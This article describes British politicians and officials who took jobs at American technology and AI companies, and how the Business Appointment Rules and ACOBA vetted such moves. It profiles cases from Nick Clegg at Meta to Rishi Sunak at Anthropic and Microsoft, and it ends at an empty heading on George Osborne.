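# British politicians and officials who moved to American AI and technology firms

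## The British rules on jobs taken after government

Since the mid-2000s, British ministers, advisers and officials have left government for policy or advisory posts at American technology firms, and since 2025 some have joined the artificial intelligence companies Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics of this "revolving door" between government and the companies it regulates or buys from suspect that the firms are paying for inside knowledge and access to former colleagues. Defenders reply that government and industry both do better work when people bring skills from one to the other.

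Even harsh critics of the present system accept that movement between government and business does some good. Lord Pickles chaired the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted jobs taken after government, from 2020 to 2025. He wrote in the foreword to ACOBA's *21st Report* that a controlled revolving door "is a good thing". The Institute for Government, a London think tank, has argued that exchange with business improves policy and adds to the civil service's skills, provided that nobody in public service is working with private gain in mind. That condition is hard to enforce, because a minister who hopes for a job at a company can favour it long before any offer exists and leave no evidence of the motive.

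Britain's Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that ministers, civil servants and special advisers take after leaving office. (A special adviser is a political appointee who works for a minister as a temporary civil servant.) The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, is responsible for the rules, and other bodies apply them.

### How an application works

For two years after leaving office, a former minister must seek advice on every job, paid or unpaid. Since 13 October 2025, former ministers have applied to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who also advises the prime minister on ministers' conduct. Sir Laurie Magnus was the adviser at the time of the change. Under the guidance in the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules*, an unpaid post, a university job or a newspaper column needs only a short "Level 1" form. A paid job at a technology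 company is a "Level 2" case, in which the applicant must describe the role in detail, along with any dealings with the employer while in office, and must not sign a contract until the final advice arrives.

The Adviser then asks the permanent secretary of the applicant's old department, its most senior official, to check this account. The department reports what contact the minister had with the employer or its competitors and what contracts or regulatory dealings the department has with them, and suggests restrictions. These reports depend on the department's records. ACOBA, which relied on the same kind of report, complained that departments often had no detailed data to hand on official meetings with outsiders, and that replies took from two to 74 working days.

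After gathering the facts, the Adviser applies the tests in the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers*. The first is whether the job could look like a reward for past favours. The second is whether the minister knew competitors' trade secrets, unannounced policy or other sensitive information that would give the employer an unfair advantage. A minister who had seen a draft bill on AI, for example, would have information that every AI company would want. The last test covers any other public concern tied to the old post. One such concern, which Magnus described in the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), is that a former minister might exploit privileged access to contacts. The Adviser must weigh these concerns against the public interest in letting former ministers start a new career or resume an old one.

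Outright refusal is rare, and conditions are close to universal: between 2020 and 2024 ACOBA attached them to every role but one, a post at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The standard set has three parts:

- The former minister must never use or disclose privileged information, meaning official information that came with the office and that the government has not made public. This duty has no end date.
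- The former minister must not lobby the government, normally for two years from leaving office.
- The former minister must not work on bids for government contracts or funding.

The rules distinguish lobbying from other contact with government. A former minister at a technology company may accept a minister's invitation to a roundtable, supply factual information or respond to a formal consultation. Asking for a meeting, making introductions or pressing the company's case unprompted is lobbying. If the job sits in a team that lobbies, the Cabinet Office expects the employer to undertake to keep the person away from that work, an arrangement known as ring-fencing. The guidance also allows former ministers to draw on the "skills and experience" they gained in office. So a company may hire someone for knowing how Whitehall reaches decisions, as long as that person passes on no unpublished facts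 and takes no part in lobbying. Outsiders can rarely check whether a former minister is using general know-how or privileged information. The statutory lobbying register is little help, because it covers only consultant lobbyists. The Ethics and Integrity Commission's *A trustworthy government must embrace openness* (October 2026) gives their share of lobbying as 4 to 6 per cent.

In riskier cases, the Adviser can bar work on particular subjects, forbid the use of contacts made in office, or impose a waiting period. Former Cabinet ministers normally wait at least three months, and the maximum wait is two years. In exceptional cases, the Adviser can call the job unsuitable.

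The applicant sees the advice in draft, can comment or add information, and must agree to abide by it before the final version is issued. The advice is published only when the person starts the job or announces it, as happened with ACOBA's letters on Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, and Liam Booth-Smith, once Sunak's chief of staff. If the applicant drops the job, the advice stays confidential. This skews the published record considerably. In each of the three years to March 2023, applicants withdrew or did not take up between 22 and 24 per cent of the roles they had asked about; in 2023–24 the share was 53 per cent. Some had found something better. Others may have been unwilling to accept the conditions, and the public never sees those cases, in which the rules had the most effect.

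Senior officials follow a slightly different process. According to ACOBA's closure notice (ACOBA, 2025), civil servants at director general level and above, and special advisers in pay band 4, apply through their department's human resources team, which passes the completed form to the Civil Service Commission, the regulator of civil service recruitment. Stuart (2025), the head of the Commission, wrote in *Advising on exits* that she and a panel of three commissioners would oversee these cases.

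### Who falls outside

The conditions last for two years from the last day in office, whatever the date of the new job. A minister who joins a company eighteen months after resigning faces six months of lobbying restrictions. One who waits more than two years does not need to seek advice and is bound only by the duty to protect privileged information. A time limit makes sense for information, since unannounced policies are soon announced or dropped, but it makes less sense for access, because a former chancellor or party leader may still know half the Cabinet a decade later.

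The rules don't cover backbench MPs who have never held government office, because they are meant to prevent misuse of that office. Parliament's codes of conduct apply to these MPs instead.

Junior advisers and officials are subject to the rules, but their own departments decide their cases. From 2011 every special adviser had to apply to ACOBA, until a 2014 revision limited this requirement to those equivalent in standing to senior civil servants. Departments publish far less about the cases they handle themselves. The Cabinet Office's *Business appointment rules advice, April to June 2026* (2026), for example, gives summaries for the two grades just below director general. ACOBA admitted that it knew little about these cases. Roughly 40,000 civil servants leave each year, and it could not tell how many should have sought advice or how many did.

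### ACOBA's record and its critics

Harold Wilson set up ACOBA in 1975 to advise on the private-sector jobs of senior civil servants. Ministers came under the system in 1995, on the recommendation of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which thought openness would secure compliance without the complication of a law. The two-year lobbying ban dates from 2011.

ACOBA's figures for Pickles's first four years as chair run as follows.

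| Year | Applications | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 235 | 12 |
| 2021–22 | 179 | 5 |
| 2022–23 | 166 | 7 |
| 2023–24 | 237 | 5 |

There were 29 known breaches against 817 applications, about 3.5 per cent, and ACOBA thought most of them inadvertent. The true number may well be higher, since ACOBA investigated the breaches that somebody reported and its staff ranged from fewer than two people to five. The 2024 election then put more than a hundred ministers out of office, and ACOBA dealt with over 370 cases in 2024–25, its largest caseload ever (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*).

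ACOBA could respond to a breach by writing a letter, publishing it and telling the government. The Institute for Government's *Jobs after government* notes that ACOBA's advice had no basis in law and that any further action was up to ministers. "The system is bust and needs fixing," Pickles wrote in the 2020–24 report, arguing that a couple of days of bad publicity only showed how feeble the rules were. He wanted ministers to sign a deed committing them to comply, with legal action among the possible penalties, and he wanted low-risk jobs taken out of the process so that staff could concentrate on the rest. The Conservative government had promised such a deed in 2023, but campaigners complained in Spotlight on Corruption's *Britain's revolving door rules are broken* (2024) that there was no sign of it nine months later. By June 2025 Pickles was telling MPs that ACOBA was "dead in the water,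 next to useless, utterly pointless", as quoted in Markson's *Revolving-doors shakeup* (2025).

The Labour government replied on 21 July 2025, when Pat McFadden (2025), then the minister responsible, told Parliament that ACOBA would close and two existing watchdogs would share its work, under the slogan of "tougher rules, fewer bodies and clearer lines of accountability". Like Pickles, McFadden wanted less effort spent on harmless jobs. He also wrote to the Civil Service Commission that applicants were waiting weeks or months, which put people off government roles and gave them a reason to bypass the process. On this argument, a faster system should produce fewer breaches.

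Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, was not convinced that this went far enough. On her final day, 12 October 2025, she warned MPs and the Cabinet Office that reorganisation would bring few of the hoped-for benefits unless the government also simplified and strengthened the rules. She said that splitting the work between two bodies might lead to unequal treatment of ministers and officials. Departments tended to treat requests for information as "important but not urgent", and moving the work to new bodies would not change that. She also thought that the system should consider conflicts of interest when people joined, rather than when they were leaving. This is her strongest criticism, because people can be tempted to please a future employer while they still hold power.

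### The system since October 2025

The main new penalty concerns severance pay. Ministers leaving office were entitled to three months' salary, regardless of how long they had served or why they left. The government now expects ministers to forgo the payment if they have served less than six months or leave after a serious breach of the Ministerial Code, the prime minister's rules of conduct. A minister who returns to paid office within three months should go without salary until the three months are up. A former minister who seriously breaches the Business Appointment Rules should repay the severance.

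Repayment is only an expectation, and the Institute for Government points out that nobody can force a former minister to repay without new legislation. Even if everyone complied, the penalty would be at most a quarter of a year's ministerial pay, which is unlikely to trouble someone on a senior salary at a technology company. A minister who served less than six months would have nothing to return. The reform contained no equivalent penalty for officials or special advisers, although Doverty had asked for consequences for all applicants.

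The early results on speed are mixed. Magnus considered 61 applications between 13 October 2025 and 31 March 2026, and gave provisional advice on new Level 2 cases in an average of 14.9 working days, including the time spent consulting departments. Stuart (2026) reported in February that the Commission took about 11 working days over comparable cases from officials, but that these cases spent another 41 days with other bodies. As Doverty said, the main delays occur in departments and elsewhere in the process.

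Her worry about unequal treatment also has some support. At McFadden's request, the Commission now considers retrospective applications, so an official who took a job without applying first can admit the error and still be subject to conditions. The text for ministers, dated the same day as the handover, keeps the old rule that the Adviser will not normally accept such applications.

Conservatives also objected that neither of ACOBA's successors has party nominees, whereas three of ACOBA's members had been nominated by the largest parties in the Commons. Alex Burghart, a shadow minister, argued that party members guarded against the suspicion that a government might use the process against its opponents, according to *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system* (Markson, 2025). The government answered that the law on the Commission's membership makes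 no provision for party nominees. That answer does not fully address the concern about former ministers, whose cases go to an adviser appointed by the prime minister of the day.

The fullest outside assessment so far came in July 2026 from the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the standards watchdog that the government had created in the same reform. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that the commission found the lack of meaningful sanctions to be a continuing weakness. It recommended a central register of serious offenders and their employers, and asked the Cabinet Office to explore penalties, including for the hiring company. Penalising the company would be a real change, since it gains from the appointment and at present risks little beyond embarrassment. But the commission did not call for the rules to have legal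 force. Evidence to its review suggested that only criminal sanctions would make the rules enforceable, and it feared that a punitive regime would deter able people from public service, though how many is unknown.

In October 2026 the watchdog's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote that momentum on standards reform had slowed. The Civil Service Commission had begun its own review of the rules for senior officials. In *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*, Markson (2026) expected the review to conclude in the autumn, after the first audits of how departments handle junior cases.

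### The evidence available

Three kinds of evidence are available for judging the moves to American technology firms. Career histories show who went where, from what post and how soon, though a short gap between office and job does not prove a bargain. Official records, chiefly the published advice letters, can show what an applicant worked on in office and what restrictions were placed on the new job. These records rely on the applicant's own account and the department's files, and none exist for jobs that begin more than two years after the person left office. Public statements show what a person has argued about regulating AI, sometimes both before and after joining a company. The new employer or events may have contributed to a change of mind, and if the person's view stayed the same, the company may have made the offer because of it.

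## Careers at Google, Facebook and Uber before the AI companies began hiring

Rachel Whetstone, Richard Allan, Theo Bertram, Verity Harding and Nick Clegg moved from British politics to technology companies before Anthropic and OpenAI began hiring from it. Only Bertram and Harding had left government recently enough for the Business Appointment Rules to matter. Career histories are the easiest evidence to find because employers, publishers and speaker agencies publish them. They usually give reliable dates but overstate achievements.

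| | Public post | Move | Gap since public post | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whetstone | Conservative adviser, including at the Home Office | Google, 2005 | At least eight years since government work | No |
| Allan | Backbench MP to 2005 | Facebook, 2009 | Four years | No |
| Bertram | Downing Street special adviser to 2010 | O2, then Google from about 2011 | Under two years | Probably |
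| Harding | Special adviser to the deputy prime minister to 2013 | Google, 2013 | Under a year | Yes |
| Clegg | Deputy prime minister to May 2015 | Facebook, October 2018 | Over three years | No |

### Rachel Whetstone

Whetstone spent the first half of her career as a political adviser in Britain and the second half in Silicon Valley. She joined Google in 2005 and was its senior vice president of communications and public policy from 2011 to 2015, according to The Org's directory profile, *Rachel Whetstone*. In those years the European Commission was investigating whether Google favoured its own services in search results, and The Holmes Report's *Rachel Whetstone* lists the company's dispute with the EU among the controversies she had to handle.

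Uber gave Whetstone the same combined job in 2015. She left in 2017, when investors were blaming bad press for Uber's troubles and she was at odds with the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, according to a Recode account cited by the Holmes Report. Facebook then put her in charge of communications for WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, and later gave her a broader corporate role. In 2018 she became chief communications officer at Netflix. PRovoke Media's *Rachel Whetstone to depart Facebook for top comms role at Netflix* quoted Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, praising "a proven communications leader". By then her record at other American companies must have counted for far more than her work at the Home Office.

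She needed nobody's approval to join Google because the Conservatives had been out of government since 1997, and work for an opposition party is not public office. When the Conservatives returned to power in 2010, she had been at Google for five years, and people she knew from politics became ministers. The rules run from the day a person leaves office, so they cannot cover contacts who come to power later.

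### Richard Allan

Richard Allan was the Liberal Democrat MP for Sheffield Hallam from 1997 to 2005. He never held government office, so the rules on jobs taken after leaving office did not apply to him. After leaving the Commons he ran government affairs for the British arm of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Facebook hired him in June 2009 to lead its policy work in Europe, and he stayed until September 2019.

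Allan had managed Nick Clegg's 2005 campaign to succeed him in Sheffield Hallam. Eleven months after Allan started at Facebook, Clegg became deputy prime minister, and that July Allan entered the House of Lords as a Liberal Democrat peer. For nine years, one of Facebook's most senior policy executives in Europe was also a member of the British legislature. Nothing in his career history indicates that he used either connection for the company, but he had the opportunity to do so, and no application process would have identified it.

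Much of the job was answering for Facebook in public. In January 2012 Allan gave evidence on privacy and malicious posts to the Leveson Inquiry into the conduct of the press. He faced a much harder session on 27 November 2018. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was investigating disinformation, and in particular Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an outside app. Five parliaments had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, to attend a joint hearing in London. Facebook refused on 12 November. Four days later the committee proposed a video link instead, in a letter published as UK Parliament's *‘International grand committee’ hearing* (2018), but Zuckerberg did not take that up either. Allan attended, sitting next to an empty chair. He took questions from 24 legislators from nine parliaments, the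 number given in UK Parliament's *Parliamentarians from across the world to question Richard Allan of Facebook* (2018).

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) shows in unusual detail how a former politician represented a technology company. Allan took personal responsibility for deciding who appeared before committees. He agreed that Facebook had damaged public trust, and Versano's *Facebook VP admits Zuckerberg's absence at hearing not great look* reported his concession that Zuckerberg's empty chair was "not great". Ian Lucas, a Labour MP, repeatedly asked him to name one app, other than the one behind the Cambridge Analytica affair, that Facebook had banned for sharing data. Allan said that the company had banned many apps for various kinds of abuse, and promised to come back with an example.

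He also told the legislators that Facebook accepted the need for regulation, and that he was working on what framework would be "in everyone's interest". The chair, Damian Collins, replied that this was for parliaments to decide. A defender of such appointments could accurately say that the committee got a courteous witness who understood its concerns and made concessions on regulation, while a critic could say, just as accurately, that it got him in place of Zuckerberg and never received the one example it kept asking for.

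### Theo Bertram

Bertram began as a regional organiser for the Labour Party and became a special adviser to Tony Blair in Downing Street in 2006. He was one of the few advisers to stay on under Gordon Brown, and rose to head of research and information at No. 10. His biography from the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, says he left in 2010, became head of public affairs at the mobile network Telefónica O2 UK, and then worked on British and European policy at Google for eight years. In 2019 he moved to the Chinese-owned video app TikTok as a vice president for public policy and government relations.

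Counting back from 2019 puts Bertram's arrival at Google in about 2011, so he probably took his first two jobs within two years of leaving Downing Street. ACOBA did not take over all special advisers' cases until 2011, so his department may well have handled the O2 case itself.

Labour was in opposition for the whole of Theo Bertram's time at O2, Google and TikTok. That made a Labour adviser an odd choice for gaining access to ministers, both in 2010 and for the rest of the decade. The companies more likely wanted someone who knew how governments work and could argue in public. At the 2023 Paris Peace Forum, for example, Bertram was TikTok's speaker on a panel about child safety online (Paris Peace Forum, *Theo Bertram*). He left the industry in 2024 to become director of the Social Market Foundation.

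### Verity Harding

Harding's move was the one that most clearly needed clearance. She advised Clegg, then deputy prime minister, until 2013 and joined Google the same year. By then she had to apply to ACOBA, whatever her rank. Her job at Google also overlapped with her work in government, which covered digital privacy, national security and human rights, according to Pembroke College, Oxford's *Why AI Needs You*. At Google she became head of security policy for Europe.

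*Verity Harding*, a profile by the speaker agency PepTalk, describes two parts of that job. One dealt with the use of YouTube by terrorist groups such as ISIS, and the other with Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition of technology companies that campaigned for new rules on how British and American police could obtain data from companies. A former adviser on national security would know how officials thought about both questions. The rules allow former advisers to use general know-how of this kind, but not privileged information such as what the government planned to ask for next.

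In 2016 Verity Harding moved from Google to DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier, as its first global head of policy. She founded the policy team and in 2017 co-founded a research and ethics unit. She also helped to set up the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum for companies and other organisations, and later became its treasurer. According to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, in 2018–19 she belonged to the expert network at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that drew up the first set of AI principles agreed between governments. The G20 later adopted them. She was therefore a DeepMind executive while helping to draft international principles for governing the company's own technology. Expert groups routinely include people from industry, where much of the expertise is, and her formal role in this one let her influence policy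 openly, without relying on former colleagues in Whitehall.

Harding went to Cambridge on secondment from DeepMind and has since left the company. She now directs the university's AI and Geopolitics Project and runs a consultancy, Formation Advisory, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*. She has also served on a Cabinet Office advisory board on digital matters.

### Nick Clegg

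Clegg led the Liberal Democrats into coalition with the Conservatives in 2010 and was deputy prime minister until the 2015 election, when his party fell from 57 seats to eight. He lost his own seat in 2017. Facebook hired him in October 2018, 17 months after the two-year limit had expired, so ACOBA had no part in the decision and published no letter about it. Allan took part in the talks that led to the appointment.

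Clegg became vice president for global affairs and communications. *Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook's New Head of Global Affairs?* (Bach, 2018) said that he would succeed Elliot Schrage and start in London before moving to California in the new year. He reported to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, according to Reuters' *Facebook hires ex UK deputy prime minister Nick Clegg* (2018). Facebook was in trouble with regulators in several countries over privacy, false news and hate speech, and BNN Bloomberg (2018) suggested that a former British politician could be especially useful in Britain, where the Cambridge Analytica investigation was under way. Clegg wrote that the company was "on a journey" that brought new responsibilities towards society. Five weeks later, at the hearing with Allan, the Canadian MP Charlie Angus complained that Facebook was always sorry and "always on a journey".

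He spent most of his first year defending the company. In April 2019 EU officials complained to him that Facebook's planned rules on political advertising would hinder people's electoral rights. In May he rejected calls to break up Facebook from Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris, who were then running for US president. In June he said there was no evidence that Russia had used Facebook to influence the Brexit referendum.

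#### Politicians' posts

In September 2019 Clegg announced that Facebook would exempt politicians' own statements from fact-checking. The company paid outside fact-checkers to review posts, and it reduced the spread of those they rated false. Facebook would also presume that a politician's post was newsworthy and leave it up even if it broke the site's rules, unless the risk of harm outweighed the public interest in seeing it. Paid advertisements still had to obey the ordinary content rules, and if a politician shared a link or video that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook would demote it.

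Clegg argued that a private company should not referee political debate in a democracy, and that voters should be able to judge politicians by their own words. Critics objected that politicians have the largest audiences, so their falsehoods do the most damage. In October Collins, who had chaired the hearing with Allan, wrote to Clegg asking him to explain the exemption. Facebook had made exceptions for newsworthy posts since 2016, two years before Clegg arrived, and Zuckerberg defended the same position in his own speeches, so the policy may owe less to Clegg's past as a party leader than it seems to. He may have extended it or only defended it better.

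#### The Oversight Board and Donald Trump

The Oversight Board is a panel of outsiders, among them lawyers, journalists and former politicians, that reviews Facebook's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on wider policy. Facebook's parent company, called Meta since October 2021, pays for the board through a trust. Zuckerberg had floated the idea of a kind of supreme court for content in April 2018, six months before he hired Clegg. *Nick Clegg*, a biography from his publisher, Penguin Random House, is therefore too generous in crediting him with creating the board. Clegg did help to build it, partly through his political contacts. He persuaded Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former Danish prime minister whom he knew from their student days at the College of Europe, to become one of its chairs.

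The board's most prominent case came early and concerned Donald Trump. On 7 January 2021, the day after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was suspending the president's accounts indefinitely. Clegg referred the decision to the board two weeks later. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that an indefinite penalty had no basis in Facebook's published rules, and it gave the company six months to choose one that did. In June Clegg announced a two-year suspension, counted from January, after which the company would ask experts whether the risk to public safety had receded. In January 2023 he announced that Trump could return, with heavier penalties for new offences.

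Some critics thought that a company should never have silenced an elected president, and others thought that it should not have let him back. The procedure was still more orderly than the first decision, with a fixed term, published reasons and an outside review. Clegg's publisher says that he "took key decisions" on both the suspension and the reinstatement. He certainly announced the later decisions and gave the reasons, but a career history can't show how much of the judgement was his and how much was that of Zuckerberg, who controlled the company.

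#### Promotion and departure

In autumn 2021 the press published internal Facebook documents leaked by a former employee, including research on the harm that the company's products might do. Clegg called it "just plain false" that Facebook had ignored its own research, and repeated this in a series of television interviews. John Harris, a *Guardian* columnist, called him the fall guy for Facebook's failures. *Nick Clegg is doing the same useful job for Meta* (2022), a University of Essex piece by an academic critic, described his original job as "essentially a well connected lobbyist and spokesman". Clegg's publisher says that he moved the company towards engagement with regulation and opened it to academic research.

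Meta promoted Nick Clegg to president of global affairs in February 2022, reporting directly to Zuckerberg. Days later Russia invaded Ukraine. City AM's *Clegg banks £10m bonus following Meta promotion* credits him with leading the company's block on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in Europe and Britain, and with a rule change that let Ukrainians call for violence against Russian soldiers. Governments had asked for the block, and both decisions were close to foreign policy, which made a former deputy prime minister a natural person to handle them.

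Clegg announced his departure at the start of January 2025, shortly before Trump's second inauguration. His successor was his deputy, Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had been deputy chief of staff in George W. Bush's White House. Within a week Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful speech. The timing is consistent with Clegg having kept the old policies in place, but also with Zuckerberg having set policy all along and changed his public representative when the politics changed.

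#### Pay and later posts

City AM, citing Bloomberg, reported that the promotion brought Clegg shares worth $12.3m (£9.4m), on top of a reported salary of £2.7m. That salary was about twenty times what he had earned as deputy prime minister.

Reports differ on how much Meta stock Nick Clegg sold. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that he had sold about $18.4m (£14.8m) of shares and still held about $21m. *Nick Clegg's Nscale shares worth $18m as data centre firm plans float* (Ingham, 2026) puts his sales between 2022 and 2024 at about £24m. Both figures are based on filings.

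In March 2026 Clegg and Sandberg joined the board of Nscale, a British data centre company whose main customers include Microsoft and Anthropic. Ingham reports that Clegg holds 917,460 shares, about 0.12 per cent of the company, and values them at $18m, based on the $35bn valuation Nscale hoped to reach in its New York listing. But 0.12 per cent of $35bn is $42m; $18m is roughly what the stake was worth at the March valuation of $14.6bn. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Nscale had still not set a price for its shares by mid-November, so they had no market price. Clegg also works with the venture capital firm Hiro Capital, and in September 2026 he spoke at HumanX, a technology conference in Amsterdam, which Constantin (2026) covered in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*.

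### What the companies were paying for

Companies rarely say in writing why they want a former politician. Nscale had to, because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to explain why its directors are qualified. Its prospectus, which Ingham quotes, cites Clegg's experience of public policy and his "deep relationships with governments and regulatory bodies worldwide". Nscale is therefore openly paying in part for his relationships, more than ten years after he left office. Some of them must date from his time at Meta, which sent him to meet heads of government for six years.

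The earlier jobs also suggest, though less explicitly, that the companies wanted access to governments. All five people dealt with governments, the press or both, and Facebook hired Clegg when it was under investigation in several countries. The Information compared his appointment with OpenAI's later hiring of the former chancellor George Osborne, and wrote that a British ex-minister made sense for Meta because European regulators were important to it. Access explains Bertram's case less well, and Whetstone's later moves look like those of any successful communications executive.

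Any effect these people had on British policy is much harder to establish. Clegg was in charge of Meta's policy in 2023 when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. His presence did not save Meta from regulation, but the law might have been tougher without him, or it might have been the same, and there is no comparable case to test this against. Minutes of meetings, drafts of the bill and the company's private submissions would be better evidence than career histories.

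Individual cases also don't show how common such moves are. TechRound published a list of them in October 2025, when Rishi Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic became public. Besides Clegg and Sunak's former chief of staff Liam Booth-Smith, it includes Cassian Horowitz, a former Downing Street communications official who went to Google, and the former ministers Amber Rudd and Joanna Shields. The list is a journalist's selection, and two of the people on it don't belong. Rudd's technology post was at Darktrace, a British company, and Shields worked for Google and Facebook before she became a minister. A proper count would start from everyone who left a ministerial or advisory post in a given period and record where each of them went, including the many who went to banks, charities or universities, or took no new job. Only a count that includes those people could show whether technology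 companies hire more former insiders than other industries do.

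## Official records of the moves to Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 ACOBA published three letters about moves from Downing Street to American companies working on AI. Two were about Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, who became a senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The third was about Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff, who also joined Anthropic. There are no such letters for George Osborne, who joined OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or for Matt Clifford, who joined Anthropic. The Business Appointment Rules no longer applied to Osborne and probably never applied to Clifford's advisory work.

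### Rishi Sunak

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) describes similar part-time jobs for Sunak in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft. Sunak told ACOBA he would give senior executives his view of economic and geopolitical trends and how they affect technology. He compared the Anthropic job to working in an internal think tank, and at Microsoft he would also speak at company events. He said neither job would involve British policy or any contact with the British government.

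Both companies would pay him, and he committed to giving the money to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. If he does, the donations largely address the criticism that he is profiting from having been prime minister. They do little to change what the companies gain by hiring him. ACOBA mentioned the donations only in its background notes.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments found that neither of Rishi Sunak's jobs, at Microsoft and Anthropic, could reasonably be seen as a reward for something he had done in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic, and the government's agreements with the company came after he left office. Sunak said that Anthropic contacted him after he stopped being leader of the opposition, and that it wanted his background in finance and technology more than his experience in office.

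According to the Anthropic letter, he had met the company once, at a roundtable on 24 May 2023. The Microsoft letter lists a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April 2023. That may be the same roundtable with the wrong month, and even a second group meeting would hardly amount to a favour. But ACOBA relied on these records and published two versions of them on the same day.

ACOBA saw a "reasonable concern" that Sunak, as a former prime minister, could give Microsoft or Anthropic unfair influence in government, at a time of heavy lobbying over how to regulate AI. It thought that if he approached the government for either company about anything, people would inevitably see it as lobbying. It was less worried about what he knew, because he had been out of office for 14 months and AI policy had moved on, but it could not be sure that all of his information was out of date.

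It attached the same five conditions to each job. Three were the standard ones on privileged information, lobbying and government contracts, and ACOBA added two for Sunak's case:

- He must confine himself to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and avoid subjects that conflict with his time as prime minister.
- He must not initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

The Cabinet Office also wanted to stop him advising clients or investors with whom he had significant dealings as prime minister. ACOBA did not impose this restriction, perhaps because he was already limited to general advice.

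#### Microsoft's contracts and investment

Microsoft had far more business with the government than Anthropic did. In October 2024, after Sunak had left, it signed an agreement on prices and terms for public bodies that buy its products. The main text of ACOBA's letter valued this at £1.4bn a year, which doesn't match the figure of about £9bn over five years in the notes. The Cabinet Office, which was itself planning to switch from Google's software to Microsoft's, thought Sunak was unlikely, as prime minister, to have been directly involved in departments' decisions on Microsoft contracts. Anthropic had signed a non-binding memorandum with the government in February 2025 to explore uses of AI in public services.

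In November 2023 Sunak had also announced a £2.5bn investment by Microsoft, which was to bring 20,000 advanced AI chips to Britain by 2026. The main text of the letter places the announcement at the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, but the notes place it at the Global Investment Summit later that month. The announcement gave Microsoft publicity and the prime minister good news, but it isn't evidence that he gave the company anything in return. He told ACOBA that he had made no commercial, policy or regulatory decisions specific to Microsoft.

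His government also passed a law that could hurt Microsoft, which makes it less likely that he was courting the company as a future employer. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the competition regulator impose special rules on dominant technology firms. An inquiry by the regulator had recommended that it consider using those powers on Microsoft and Amazon, which dominate cloud computing.

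The same conditions therefore affected the two companies differently. The ban on contract advice mattered more at Microsoft, which had billions of pounds of public-sector business to protect, while the limits on policy advice and contact with officials probably mattered more at Anthropic, which was still building its British business.

#### How long the conditions lasted

Sunak left office on 5 July 2024, so every condition with a time limit ended in July 2026. Because he announced the jobs on 9 October 2025, those conditions covered just under nine months of his work for the companies. The ban on using privileged information continues indefinitely. The House of Commons ban on paid lobbying also applies to him for as long as he is an MP.

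The government apparently sought Sunak's advice during those nine months. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Rishi Sunak tells CEOs to move fast on AI*, a *Fortune* newsletter published that March, that the business department "regularly contacts Sunak to ask for advice". This would not breach the ban on initiating contact, since the department approached him, but the lobbying ban would still apply to anything he said in reply to further his employers' interests. Ahmed did not say what the department asked about, and officials have reasons to consult a former prime minister that are unrelated to his employers. Still, the conditions did not prevent a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic from regularly advising a government department.

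In his entry in the register of MPs' interests, published on 29 October (UK Parliament, 2025), Sunak recorded that the Anthropic job had begun on 9 October and that he had consulted ACOBA. The entry gives no sum, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic pays him or whether the money reaches the charity.

### Liam Booth-Smith

Booth-Smith's job was closer to lobbying than Sunak's, and the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) restricted it more tightly. It was a full-time post in external affairs, which deals with governments and other outside bodies. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) of 24 June describes the role as helping to develop Anthropic's policies, contacting organisations across Europe that were interested in its work, and helping its leaders explain their views on the effects of AI.

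ACOBA saw only a limited risk that Booth-Smith's job at Anthropic would look like a reward. Anthropic had advertised the post and he had applied for it, which is better evidence against a private deal than anything in the Sunak letters. Booth-Smith told the committee that his only contact with the company while in office was at the May 2023 roundtable, which he observed without speaking.

The Cabinet Office suggested only the standard conditions, but ACOBA added three more. Booth-Smith must not:

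- advise on policies that he had worked on as chief of staff, or advise clients he had dealt with in that job;
- lobby people he had met through that job, in other governments or in outside organisations, to win business for Anthropic;
- have any engagement with the British government on Anthropic's behalf.

The last of these has an exception, because ACOBA wrote in the same letter that contact initiated by the government would not break the rules. Booth-Smith also expected to attend or speak at occasional events where ministers or officials would be present. Anthropic had hired someone else to deal with the British government, and it confirmed in writing that Booth-Smith would not lobby.

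His restrictions ran for about a year, until July 2026. He is a member of the House of Lords, whose code of conduct bans paid lobbying. He told ACOBA that he would keep following that code after the restrictions ended, so their expiry changed less for him than it would have for an adviser without a peerage.

Dividing the work this way stops a former official from calling a minister himself, but it is much harder to stop him from telling a colleague whom to call and which argument will work. ACOBA banned even indirect use of his contacts, but it had no way to monitor conversations inside a company.

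### George Osborne

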